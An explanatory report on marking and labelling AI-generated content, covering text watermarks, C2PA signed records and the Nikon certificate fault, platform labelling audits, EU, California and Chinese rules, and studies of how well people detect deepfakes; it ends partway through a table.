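Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, to comply with the EU AI Act. Models launched since 2 August have the watermark from the start, and the company has added it to many older ones. It now lists 19 marked models. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model samples words. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Images and other supported files from Claude receive a signed record instead.

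OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In October it announced that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU with its own watermark, textGrain, over the following weeks. Customers elsewhere can turn on textGrain for certain models through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

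Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, July 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading SynthID. Massin does not specify which products carry the mark, so the announcement is weaker evidence of use than OpenAI's own account. Companies that share the technology may also use different keys. Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from another company's model, even if that model uses SynthID-Text too, so someone with a text of unknown origin may have to check it with each company separately.

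## Signed records of where a file came from

An image watermark usually has room for only a short code, while a signed record can describe a file's whole history, including the camera that took a photo and the edits that followed. A signed record can also help show that a photo is genuine, whereas companies mostly use watermarks to mark AI output. The main standard for these records is C2PA. To see how it works, suppose that a press photographer takes a photo of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard.

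### From the camera to the reader

The camera attaches a manifest to the photo. As C2PA (2025) explains, a manifest has three parts:

- Assertions are statements about the file, such as the camera model or the time of capture. The standard defines 20 types, and companies can add their own. Every manifest must include a list of actions, such as "created", and a hard binding, which ties the manifest to one exact image.
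- The claim links the assertions together.
- The claim signature covers the claim and exposes any later change to it.

The hard binding uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. With the common hash function SHA-256, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code, so a matching code is very strong evidence that two files are identical. The camera hashes the image data, leaving out the space that holds the manifest, and stores the result in the hard binding. It then puts a hash of each assertion in the claim and signs the claim. If someone changed one pixel, the image's hash would no longer match the one in the hard binding. If they also rewrote the hard binding to fit the new pixels, its hash would no longer match the one in the signed claim.

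A digital signature needs two related keys. The camera keeps a private key secret and uses it to sign, while anyone can check the signature with the public key. In RSA, one of several signature schemes, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. For a hash h, the signature s is

s = h^d mod n

and the check is

s^e mod n = h

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Take n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. If the hash is 4, the signature is 4⁷ mod 33, or 16. A reader computes 16³ mod 33, gets 4 and sees that it matches the hash. If someone alters the data and the hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer fits, and making a new one requires d. With an n as small as 33, anyone could work out d, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

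The public key does not show who holds the private key, so the camera includes a certificate in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. The authority signs the certificate with its own key. Web browsers use certificates in the same way to check the identity of websites.

The camera can also send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed date and time. Without this time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires. A photographer who was offline can add the time-stamp later, before the certificate expires.

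An editor at the newspaper crops and brightens the photo. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hard binding no longer matches the file. The editing program therefore writes a second manifest with a new hash, a list of the edits and its own signature. This manifest includes the camera's manifest as an "ingredient", in this case the parent of the new file. Other ingredients can be components, such as a clip within a longer video, or inputs, such as the prompt given to an AI generator.

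When the editing program adds the camera's manifest, it checks the manifest and records the result. A reader who has only the edited photo can still check the camera's signature, but relies on the editing program to have compared the camera's hash with the original pixels.

Finally, the reader opens the photo in a validator, a program that checks manifests. The validator checks the signature, confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on a trusted list, and compares the image's hash with the one in the newest manifest.

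### What a valid result proves

If all these checks succeed, the holder of a particular key signed the record and nobody has changed the file or the record since. The result does not prove that the street was flooded on the stated day or rule out that the photographer staged the scene. The standard's technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity.

A record with a valid signature can still be wrong, because the signer may state something false, on purpose or by mistake. For example, a picture library that adds records to old photos might give the wrong date, or an editing program might fail to record that someone pasted in an AI-generated object.

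### Who counts as a trusted signer

Anyone can create a pair of keys and a certificate, so validators need a list of authorities to trust. C2PA maintains one list of authorities that issue signing certificates and another of time-stamping authorities. An earlier interim list closed to new entries on 1 January 2026. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which provides open-source tools for the standard, reports in *Trust lists* that C2PA's public Verify website was still using the interim list after that date. Files signed while an interim certificate was valid remain valid under the older rules, but validators must distinguish them from files signed under the new rules.

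To get a certificate under the new list, a company must put its product through the conformance programme, which C2PA opened in 2025. The programme also covers validators and certificate authorities. Applicants sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that they qualify. C2PA publishes a list of the products that meet the requirements.

The programme has two security levels, called assurance levels. A higher level means greater confidence that a product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions* from SSL.com, which sells the certificates, says that Level 1 covers software such as editing programs and cloud services, while Level 2 requires dedicated hardware to protect the private key. The authority that issues a certificate records the level in it.

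Young and colleagues recommend that device makers use version 2.3 of the standard or later, so that certificates reflect how secure the signing device is. C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3, which also supports live video and plain text documents, in February. But Young and colleagues found no guidance on how validators should display these security levels. Until such guidance exists, a reader may see the same reassuring result for a well-protected camera and a poorly protected program.

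### The Nikon certificates

A camera can sign a false record even if nobody steals its key. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released an update for its Z6III camera that added C2PA signing through the Nikon Authenticity Service. The company confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Its notice, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), did not describe the fault.

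The photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the Nikon Z6 III could sign images it had not captured under its own certified process. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The key and signature were genuine, but the camera had not adequately checked what it was signing.

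Nikon then emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. The email warned that credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance", so honest photographers lost their proof too. The suspension stopped new certificates from being issued, but a camera that already had one could keep signing images until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service.

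Revoking the certificates did not immediately solve the problem, because the available validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his images failed validation, as they should have. He asked the developers of one open-source validator to turn it on by default. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

Part of the difficulty is how the standard handles old signatures. A time-stamp can show that a certificate was valid when the camera signed the photo, so a validator does not need to check the certificate's current status online. According to an older version of C2PA's security guidance, manifests can stay valid even after the authority revokes the certificate. This makes sense if a thief steals a key in June, because photos from May are still trustworthy, but it does not help when the camera was unreliable from the day the service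 began.

The service was still disabled in August 2026, almost a year later, according to *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), a post on the fan site Nikon Rumors.

### Finding a record after someone removes it

Taking a screenshot loses the manifest, and some social media sites also discard it when they process an upload. The signature cannot prevent this, because it only protects a record that is still there.

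C2PA lets companies store a copy of a file's manifest in an online repository and find it again through a watermark or a fingerprint. The watermark carries an identifier that points to the stored manifest. The user's computer may be able to read the identifier and send it to the repository without uploading the photo. There is no central repository, and C2PA members are still discussing how a validator should find the right one for an unfamiliar file.

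A fingerprint can also lead to the manifest. In one simple kind, a program divides the image into squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the image's average and 0 for each that is darker. This example uses four squares and invented brightness values:

| Image | Brightness of the four squares | Average | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood photo | 200, 180, 40, 60 | 120 | 1100 |
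| Compressed copy | 196, 182, 43, 59 | 120 | 1100 |
| Unrelated beach photo | 150, 140, 90, 100 | 120 | 1100 |

The fingerprint survives compression, but the beach photo has the same one. Real fingerprints are much longer, and some use wave patterns or neural networks instead of squares, so accidental matches are rarer. An attacker can still sometimes alter an image to create a false match or avoid a true one. A small edit that changes the meaning of a photo may also leave its fingerprint unchanged.

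Fingerprint databases are expensive to run, especially if they store a code for every frame of a video or a thumbnail for human reviewers. A company that replaces its fingerprint method may not be able to convert its old codes. Even so, Google's Content ID uses fingerprints to find copyrighted material.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues examined what a validator should conclude when it checks a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed that a company had made and signed the file in a secure cloud service, used all three methods and linked its databases. They then considered the possible effects of attacks, edits or technical errors. For example, the manifest could be missing, or it could be present with either a matching hash or the wrong one.

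With three possible results for the manifest and five each for the watermark and the fingerprint, there are 75 combinations on paper. The study lists 60 of them, presumably because the others are contradictory or unlikely. Counting its verdicts gives this breakdown:

| Verdict | Combinations | Usual reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media validates | 16 | The attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file | High |
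| Match | 4 | The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches | High |
| Possible match | 8 | The fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches | Low or lowest |
| Media modified | 10 | The validator finds a stored manifest, but its hash does not match | Low or lowest |
| Indeterminate | 22 | The validator finds no usable manifest, or the results conflict | Low, lowest or none |

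Some combinations are far more common than others, so the 20 high-confidence combinations do not give a file a one-in-three chance of a reliable result. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable record until more companies adopt C2PA. In 16 of the 20, a valid attached manifest is enough for high confidence, regardless of the watermark or fingerprint.

In the other four, the watermark is used only to find the signed manifest. Confidence comes from comparing the file's hash with the one in that manifest, which works if someone strips out the manifest but leaves the image data untouched. If a website also resizes or recompresses the photo, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash will not match and confidence will be low.

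Young and colleagues do not give fingerprints the same status because of the risk of false matches. That risk is a good reason to distrust a fingerprint by itself, but it is less convincing in the eight "possible match" cases, where the exact hash also matches. Mathematically, the hash match is equally strong evidence however the validator found the manifest. Young and colleagues attribute the lower rating to the fingerprints' precision, but that should not matter once the validator has confirmed an exact copy.

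They recommend that public validators show only high-confidence results and that companies give investigators access to the weaker ones. This would prevent many misleading labels but leave ordinary readers with no information about many recompressed copies. They also expect that well-resourced attackers, such as states, could defeat all three methods.

### Why offline cameras need secure hardware

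The study's best results apply to files made and signed online. In a cloud service, professional administrators control the program and the keys. The owner of a laptop or ordinary camera has much more control over the device and may be able to change its software.

On many devices, hiding the private key does not prevent its misuse, because an unauthorised program can use the key through the protected hardware even though it cannot copy it. The program that writes the manifest therefore has to run in a protected area too, and the path from the image sensor to that area has to be secure. In the Nikon incident, a genuine key was used to sign input that was not genuine.

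Young and colleagues consider the problem fairly manageable on modern phones. Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has bypassed the phone's security restrictions, and the phone can provide signed evidence that the manifest program is running unmodified. Personal computers are much harder to secure because the owner usually has full administrative access. Some high-end cameras have secure chips, but simpler models may not.

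As a result, the high-confidence system is currently best at showing that a cloud service made an AI image, but weaker at showing that a camera took a real photo, which is what news organisations most need. Signing every file over the internet would not be a good solution, because people often record important events where the internet is slow, unavailable or deliberately shut down.

Camera makers are offering the press complete systems for verifying the history of photos. Canon (2026) announced in May that it would introduce one for news organisations, first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It issues certificates, adds time-stamps and verifies the history of photos from two professional cameras, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* is available to both news organisations and individual photographers. It includes a depth check intended to distinguish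 a real scene from a photo of a flat screen, because an ordinary signature cannot tell them apart. As of December 2026, the service for individual photographers covers still images but not video.

### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues describe reversal attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. Some of these attacks work even when every signature is valid.

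Someone can discredit a real photo by making a trivial edit with an AI tool. The tool correctly records that AI modified the photo, but if a website reduces that record to the label "AI", viewers may dismiss the entire photo. Young and colleagues suggest showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the edited area, so that viewers can see how little changed. This would help only viewers who look at the details as well as the label.

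Someone can use a certificate stolen from a real device to attach a false record of camera capture to an AI image. A validator can reject the record only if the theft is known and the validator's information is up to date. Security levels could also help by showing viewers when the signing device was poorly protected.

Older kinds of metadata are even easier to misuse. Many cameras record the date and place of a photo in the Exif format, which has no signature. Changing the date could make an old disaster look current, or the reverse. A website that showed Exif data and signed records without distinguishing them would make both look equally trustworthy. Someone can also paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture that has no record.

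Young and colleagues argue that a signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against a false claim that a real photo is fake, but the photographer must have signed it before the dispute. They also suggest that photographers could store their manifests in a shared system, so that an investigator could find the original record and its date even if someone later signed an altered copy.

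### Photographers' privacy

A record that helps readers trust a photo could also help someone identify the photographer. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA products can automatically record precise locations and details about creators. An additional identity assertion lets a named person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making the file. C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment of possible harms that governments or others could misuse the system and that its use could lead to human rights violations.

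One reply is that signing is optional and need not reveal a person's name. An older version of C2PA's security guidance allows the signer to be anonymous, to be a device, or to use a pseudonym. This hides photographers' identities from most readers, but not necessarily from the company that issues the certificate. Nikon, for example, offered certificates to people who had registered with its cloud service. Such a company might be able to connect a signed photo with a customer's account.

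C2PA also allows redaction, so the newspaper could remove the flood photo's location from the record before publishing it. However, some types of assertion cannot be redacted, and the World Privacy Forum notes that redacted information may sometimes still be accessible. An earlier copy of the file could still contain it. Companies that build C2PA products may also fail to follow the standard's privacy guidance.

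Pseudonyms and redaction do not help people whose files have no signed record. As signed photos and videos become common, people may start to distrust unsigned ones, including videos of human rights abuses filmed on cheap or old phones. Young and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for research into how people respond to a mix of signed and unsigned content. They also suggest that validators could eventually state that a file's origin cannot be determined. This neutral message may reduce suspicion, but a witness with an unsupported phone would still have to prove the video's origin in some other way.

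## Labels on platforms and the laws that require them

Most people who see an AI-made picture online never check it for a watermark or a signed record. They rely on the platform to label it. For that to happen, the generator has to mark the file, the mark has to survive until the upload, and the platform has to look for that kind of mark and show viewers the result. If each of these four steps had an independent 90% chance of working, about 66% of files would get a label.

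*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, whose policies describe automatic labels based on marks in uploaded files. Pinterest also runs detectors for images without obvious marks, and TikTok and YouTube require users to disclose realistic AI content, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026).

### What happened to marked files

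Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has tested these promises twice. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images or videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 of them (33%). For its second, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms.

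The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news media, worked out which marks each platform had recognised. OpenAI and Google state in a C2PA manifest that AI made the file. Meta states it in Digital Source Type, an ordinary metadata field that IPTC designed. The table combines Indicator's results with the analysis by IPTC (2026).

| Platform | AI content labelled | Marks recognised |
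|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's field |
| Pinterest | 67% | C2PA from OpenAI and Meta's field, but not C2PA from Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | C2PA from OpenAI, but not Meta's field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's field; no details for the others |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Meta's field on some images, but apparently not C2PA |

If the test files were split evenly among the three companies, a platform that recognised two companies' marks would label about 67% of them. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore probably failed on particular formats rather than at random, and a test with more Meta files would have lowered LinkedIn's score. Pinterest missed Google's records because Google and OpenAI use different versions of C2PA. The upload device also affected the results.

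IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of mark. IPTC has an interest in the use of its own field, but the advice is sensible because either mark could then trigger a label. However, the ordinary field is as easy to fake as Exif data.

All the platforms except Instagram did better in March than in October. In a later audit, which *Unspectacular Feed* summarises, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files with standard AI marks to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the files and commonly removed the marks. According to *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which appears to be the paper on the same audit, the researchers looked for labels 24 hours after each upload and then downloaded the posts. Indicator tested a different mix of platforms and generators, so the 61% is not evidence of further progress.

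Such audits use files from companies that try to mark their output. Labels are rarer on material that other people post. Rijsbosch and colleagues found them on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in their sample. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* covers six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. Professional fact-checkers identified false or misleading posts, and only 16.5% of those with AI-generated images or video had a visible label. Some of these files may never have had a mark, so the platforms may not be responsible for every missing label.

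Platforms can also label genuine work by mistake. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that a label does not affect a video's recommendations or its ability to earn money, which limits the harm. But *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with a way to appeal a wrong label.

### Why records disappear

An image file stores its metadata separately from the picture. When a platform makes a smaller version, its software decodes the picture into pixels, resizes it and writes a new file. The new file has no manifest unless the software copies the manifest from the original. Manifests can also be lost on a content delivery network, a group of servers that keep copies of a website's files close to its visitors. These servers often re-encode images to suit different screens and connections.

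Copying the manifest is not enough, because its hash would not match the re-encoded image. The platform would have to sign a new manifest for every version, as an editing program does.

Platforms also have reasons to remove metadata deliberately. A phone photo's metadata may include the exact location of someone's home, and deleting all of it is simpler than deciding which fields are safe to keep. Deleting metadata also makes files smaller. A manifest can contain certificates and a thumbnail, which add a lot of data to a small preview image.

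A platform can still label a file if it reads the manifest before deleting it, but anyone who downloads the file and posts it elsewhere uploads a copy without the manifest. Some platforms read the manifest but show users nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data only internally.

Signed records are also rare on the open web. IPTC's Metawatch project collects images from websites, many of them news sites, and checks each one for a manifest. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had one. Thirteen of the manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image, which typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes the file.

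Four of the 15 images with a manifest came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI, Adobe, Canva and IPTC signed the manifests, and none of them makes cameras. The crawl cannot show how many of the other 6,830 images once had a manifest, but readers now have almost none to check.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act places separate duties on providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance that independent experts drafted, reproduces the legal text:

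- Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that software can detect them as AI-made. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".
- Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is AI-made. For an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, they can do this in a way that does not spoil it. They must also disclose AI text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

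The disclosure must be clear and appear no later than when a person first encounters the content. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's hidden mark does not replace the deployer's visible label, and a spell-check or quick sign-off does not count as human review. The guidelines also exempt providers from marking source code, very short outputs such as image captions, and the results of minor edits such as cropping.

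Two gaps limit which deepfakes viewers will see labelled. Under the Act, a person who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer, so someone who posts a deepfake as a private joke has no duty to label it. Article 50 also does not require platforms to label what their users post. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce certain risks and lists labelling deepfakes as one possible measure.

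The duties began in stages:

| Date | What changed or will change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 took effect for deployers and for newly launched generators |
| 2 December 2026 | The grace period for marking ended for generators already on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Providers that signed the Code must have made their watermark detection interoperable |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, introduced the grace period, but only for marking by providers. Deployers do not have to label deepfakes they published before August.

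*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that a provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million faces a fine of at most €60,000.

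### Two layers of marking

The Code is based on the premise that no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements for images, audio, video and text documents such as PDFs. Providers that sign it therefore agree to use both signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark, which is meant to remain when the metadata is lost. The Code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026) concludes that only C2PA fits its description.

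Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. Providers may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output, but these cannot replace the other layers.

Signatories must offer a free way to check for their marks. They may restrict text watermark detectors to verified experts because the results are less reliable, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers must always have free access. Detection without marks is optional. The experts who drafted the Code did not consider such detection mature enough to meet the legal requirements.

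The February 2027 deadline is meant to spare people from trying each company's detector in turn. Signatories can choose a common method for sending a query to the right detectors, a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, a shared detector, or another solution that works about as well.

The Code provides deployers with an icon built around the letters "AI", with versions for fully generated and modified content. The label should be part of the image or video where possible. It would then survive a screenshot and would not depend on the platform, although someone could still crop it out. Audio deepfakes need a spoken notice or a similar signal at the start.

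### Who has signed, and who offers a detector

According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the Code by 18 November 2026. The 103 signatories of the providers' part include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI were not on the list. The law still applies to companies that have not signed, and they have to show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

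Signing does not guarantee that the tools work. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers in August 2026 for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. The EU grace period was still running, but California already required such detectors.

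### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It applies to providers with at least a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content, offer users a visible one and provide a public detector. A 2025 amendment requires large platforms, starting in January 2027, to show users the available provenance data and not knowingly remove it.

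China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require AI generators to add a hidden label to a file's metadata and, where the content could mislead people, a visible one. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that AI made the content. If there is no hidden label, they must describe the content as possibly AI-made when the uploader says it is AI-made, or as suspected AI content when they find other traces of AI generation.

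The Chinese metadata format differs from C2PA. The files from the Chinese generator Kling that *Drowning in AI Slop* examined carried a metadata label called "AIGC", and a C2PA checker returned an error for them. A platform that reads only C2PA would not recognise such a file as AI-made.

### Campaign videos in the 2026 midterms

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos for the November US midterm elections that were made at least partly with AI. More than 70% carried no disclosure of it, Fortune reported that month. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, but one video showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave.

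The true share without a disclosure may be higher, because researchers can find labelled AI videos more easily. But the 70% figure does not separate artificial background shots from invented speeches, which are much more likely to mislead voters.

A hidden mark from the generator would not have informed viewers by itself. Article 50 does not apply to American campaigns addressing American voters. If it did, the campaign would have had to put a visible label on the false monologue, because a campaign is a professional user. US rules on AI in political advertising vary by state.

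### Does the law assume more than the techniques deliver?

Paul, Weiss argues that the technology for marking and labelling "is not yet up to the task". The argument is strongest for text. The Code lists paraphrasing and repeated translation among the ordinary changes that marks should survive, but in OpenAI's own tests, its text watermark rarely survived changes to a quarter of the words. Generators that people run on their own computers are another problem. For open-source systems, the Code lets providers meet one of its commitments, a ban on removing metadata, by advising users not to remove it. In its response to an earlier draft, WITNESS (2026) had called for stronger rules on open-weight models and public reporting.

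According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the law requires providers to do only what is technically feasible, and the Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. This makes the law realistic but also hard to enforce. The Code sets no maximum error rate, and companies may test their marks against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, so a provider could comply with a watermark that often fails.

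In the audits of images and video, LinkedIn labelled every file from OpenAI and Google, which shows that platforms can read these marks at upload. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. His claim is fair for a platform that only needs to read a mark and show a label, but too simple for one that wants to keep a valid record on every resized copy. The EU has made marking compulsory for generators, but its Code only encourages platforms to preserve the metadata.

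## What people can tell, and what labels do to belief

A label, a watermark or a signed record helps only if it changes what a viewer concludes. Most files reach people without any of these, so viewers usually have to rely on their own eyes and ears.

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total, in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, reports overall accuracy of 55.5%, with a confidence interval of 48.9% to 62.1%. Guessing would score 50% on an even mix of real and fake items.

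| Type of content | Accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |

Every interval includes 50%, so the researchers concluded that people perform at chance level. But the intervals are wide enough to be compatible with a modest real ability as well. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found almost the same accuracy, 56.1%, but this result was above chance.

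### Recent images, videos and voices

How well people identify AI-generated images depends heavily on which images the researchers chose. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from 12,500 players of a Microsoft quiz in August 2024. The players were right 62% of the time, and did best on images of people and worst on landscapes. Only three images fooled more than 80% of players, and all three were real photographs. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used deliberately difficult Midjourney pictures, and its 165 users scored 54%.

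By contrast, the 1,664 adults in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) scored 85.2% at telling real portraits from versions of them made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, after four practice rounds with feedback. Many of the AI portraits may have had a recognisable style, since participants often said they looked for a painting-like appearance, and phone users who did so scored slightly higher. A follow-up analysis, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports average scores of 88.5% for people in their 20s and 65.9% for people in their 60s.

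In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults 18 silent video clips each, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Average accuracy was 62.5%, with a margin of about ±0.9 points. That margin reflects differences between viewers but not the choice of clips, and a different set of clips could have changed the score by much more.

In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers were 60% accurate. They recognised 79% of clips AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from text. Videos from newer generators seem to be harder to spot. In *DF26* (2026), people recognised 52.6% of fakes from recent video generators, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other datasets. Their accuracy on real videos was similar in all three.

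*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used clones of 220 speakers. Its 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones as clones (±1.9 points) and 67.4% of the real voices as real (±1.7 points). Another 304 people heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, they said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely confused two real people with similar voices, so the clones convincingly imitated particular people, which is what a fraudster needs. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones do not sound more human than real voices, although some AI faces look more human than real ones.

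### Ability and bias

Someone who answers "real" every time will accept every genuine item and miss every fake. Researchers therefore separate sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell the two apart, from the response criterion (c), a general lean towards one answer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of fakes that people call fake, and F is the share of genuine items that they call fake. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell real from fake. A positive c means they lean towards answering "real", and a negative c means they lean towards "fake".

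The table shows these formulas applied to average results from four of the studies above and from *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), in which separate groups judged images of everyday and "special" scenes.

| Study | Fakes recognised | Genuine items accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, portraits | 84.7% | 85.7% | 2.09 | 0.02 |
| Xue and colleagues, video | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
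| Barrington and colleagues, voices | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video | 57% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| *Bridging the Gap*, everyday scenes | 58.3% | 80.1% | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| *Bridging the Gap*, special scenes | 39.6% | 79.4% | 0.56 | 0.54 |

People who judged special scenes told real from fake about as well as those who watched Sarfraz and colleagues' videos, but missed many more fakes because they leaned strongly towards "real". On average, Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers answered "AI" less than half the time, which does not support the general bias towards "AI" that the paper describes. The bias may be limited to natural scenery, where viewers mistook about 52% of the real clips for AI.

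Familiarity with a face also affects how readily people call a video fake. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a study with 24 participants, people rejected as fake 28.2% of genuine clips of unfamiliar faces but only 9.6% of those of familiar ones. People may therefore be more suspicious of a real video of an unknown witness than of one of a celebrity.

People are also poor judges of their own ability. The lowest-scoring quarter of Xue and colleagues' participants expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Luck explains part of this pattern, because with only 18 clips, a few unlucky guesses can put someone in the bottom quarter. Overconfident participants were also more willing to share videos they believed were real.

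### Training and help from a detector

Help such as feedback, AI support or exaggerating a fake's distortions brought accuracy to 65.1% (55.2% to 74.5%) across 15 results that Diel and colleagues pooled. Stockner and colleagues report 62.2% for similar experiments with faces. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, found mixed results.

In *Bridging the Gap*, people's accuracy rose after they had seen examples, from 42.1% to 55.9% on AI images and from 77.5% to 81.9% on real ones. The training therefore did not simply make them more suspicious, which can lead people to catch more fakes but reject more genuine items. Their d′ nearly doubled, from 0.56 to 1.06, although practice at the test may account for some of the gain. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a 30-minute lesson also helped US government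 analysts tell real images from AI ones. They took the lesson in 2024, so it may be less useful with newer generators.

A detector's advice can help too. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites research in which AI predictions or explanations made people more accurate. However, people also follow wrong advice. Matthew Groh and colleagues found in 2022 that a model's predictions improved viewers' accuracy overall but often reduced it when the model was wrong.

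A viewer's accuracy can depend heavily on the detector. Suppose that a viewer is right 60% of the time without help, and follows the detector's answer on half of all files.

| Detector's accuracy | Viewer's accuracy when the detector is right | Viewer's accuracy when it is wrong | Viewer's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
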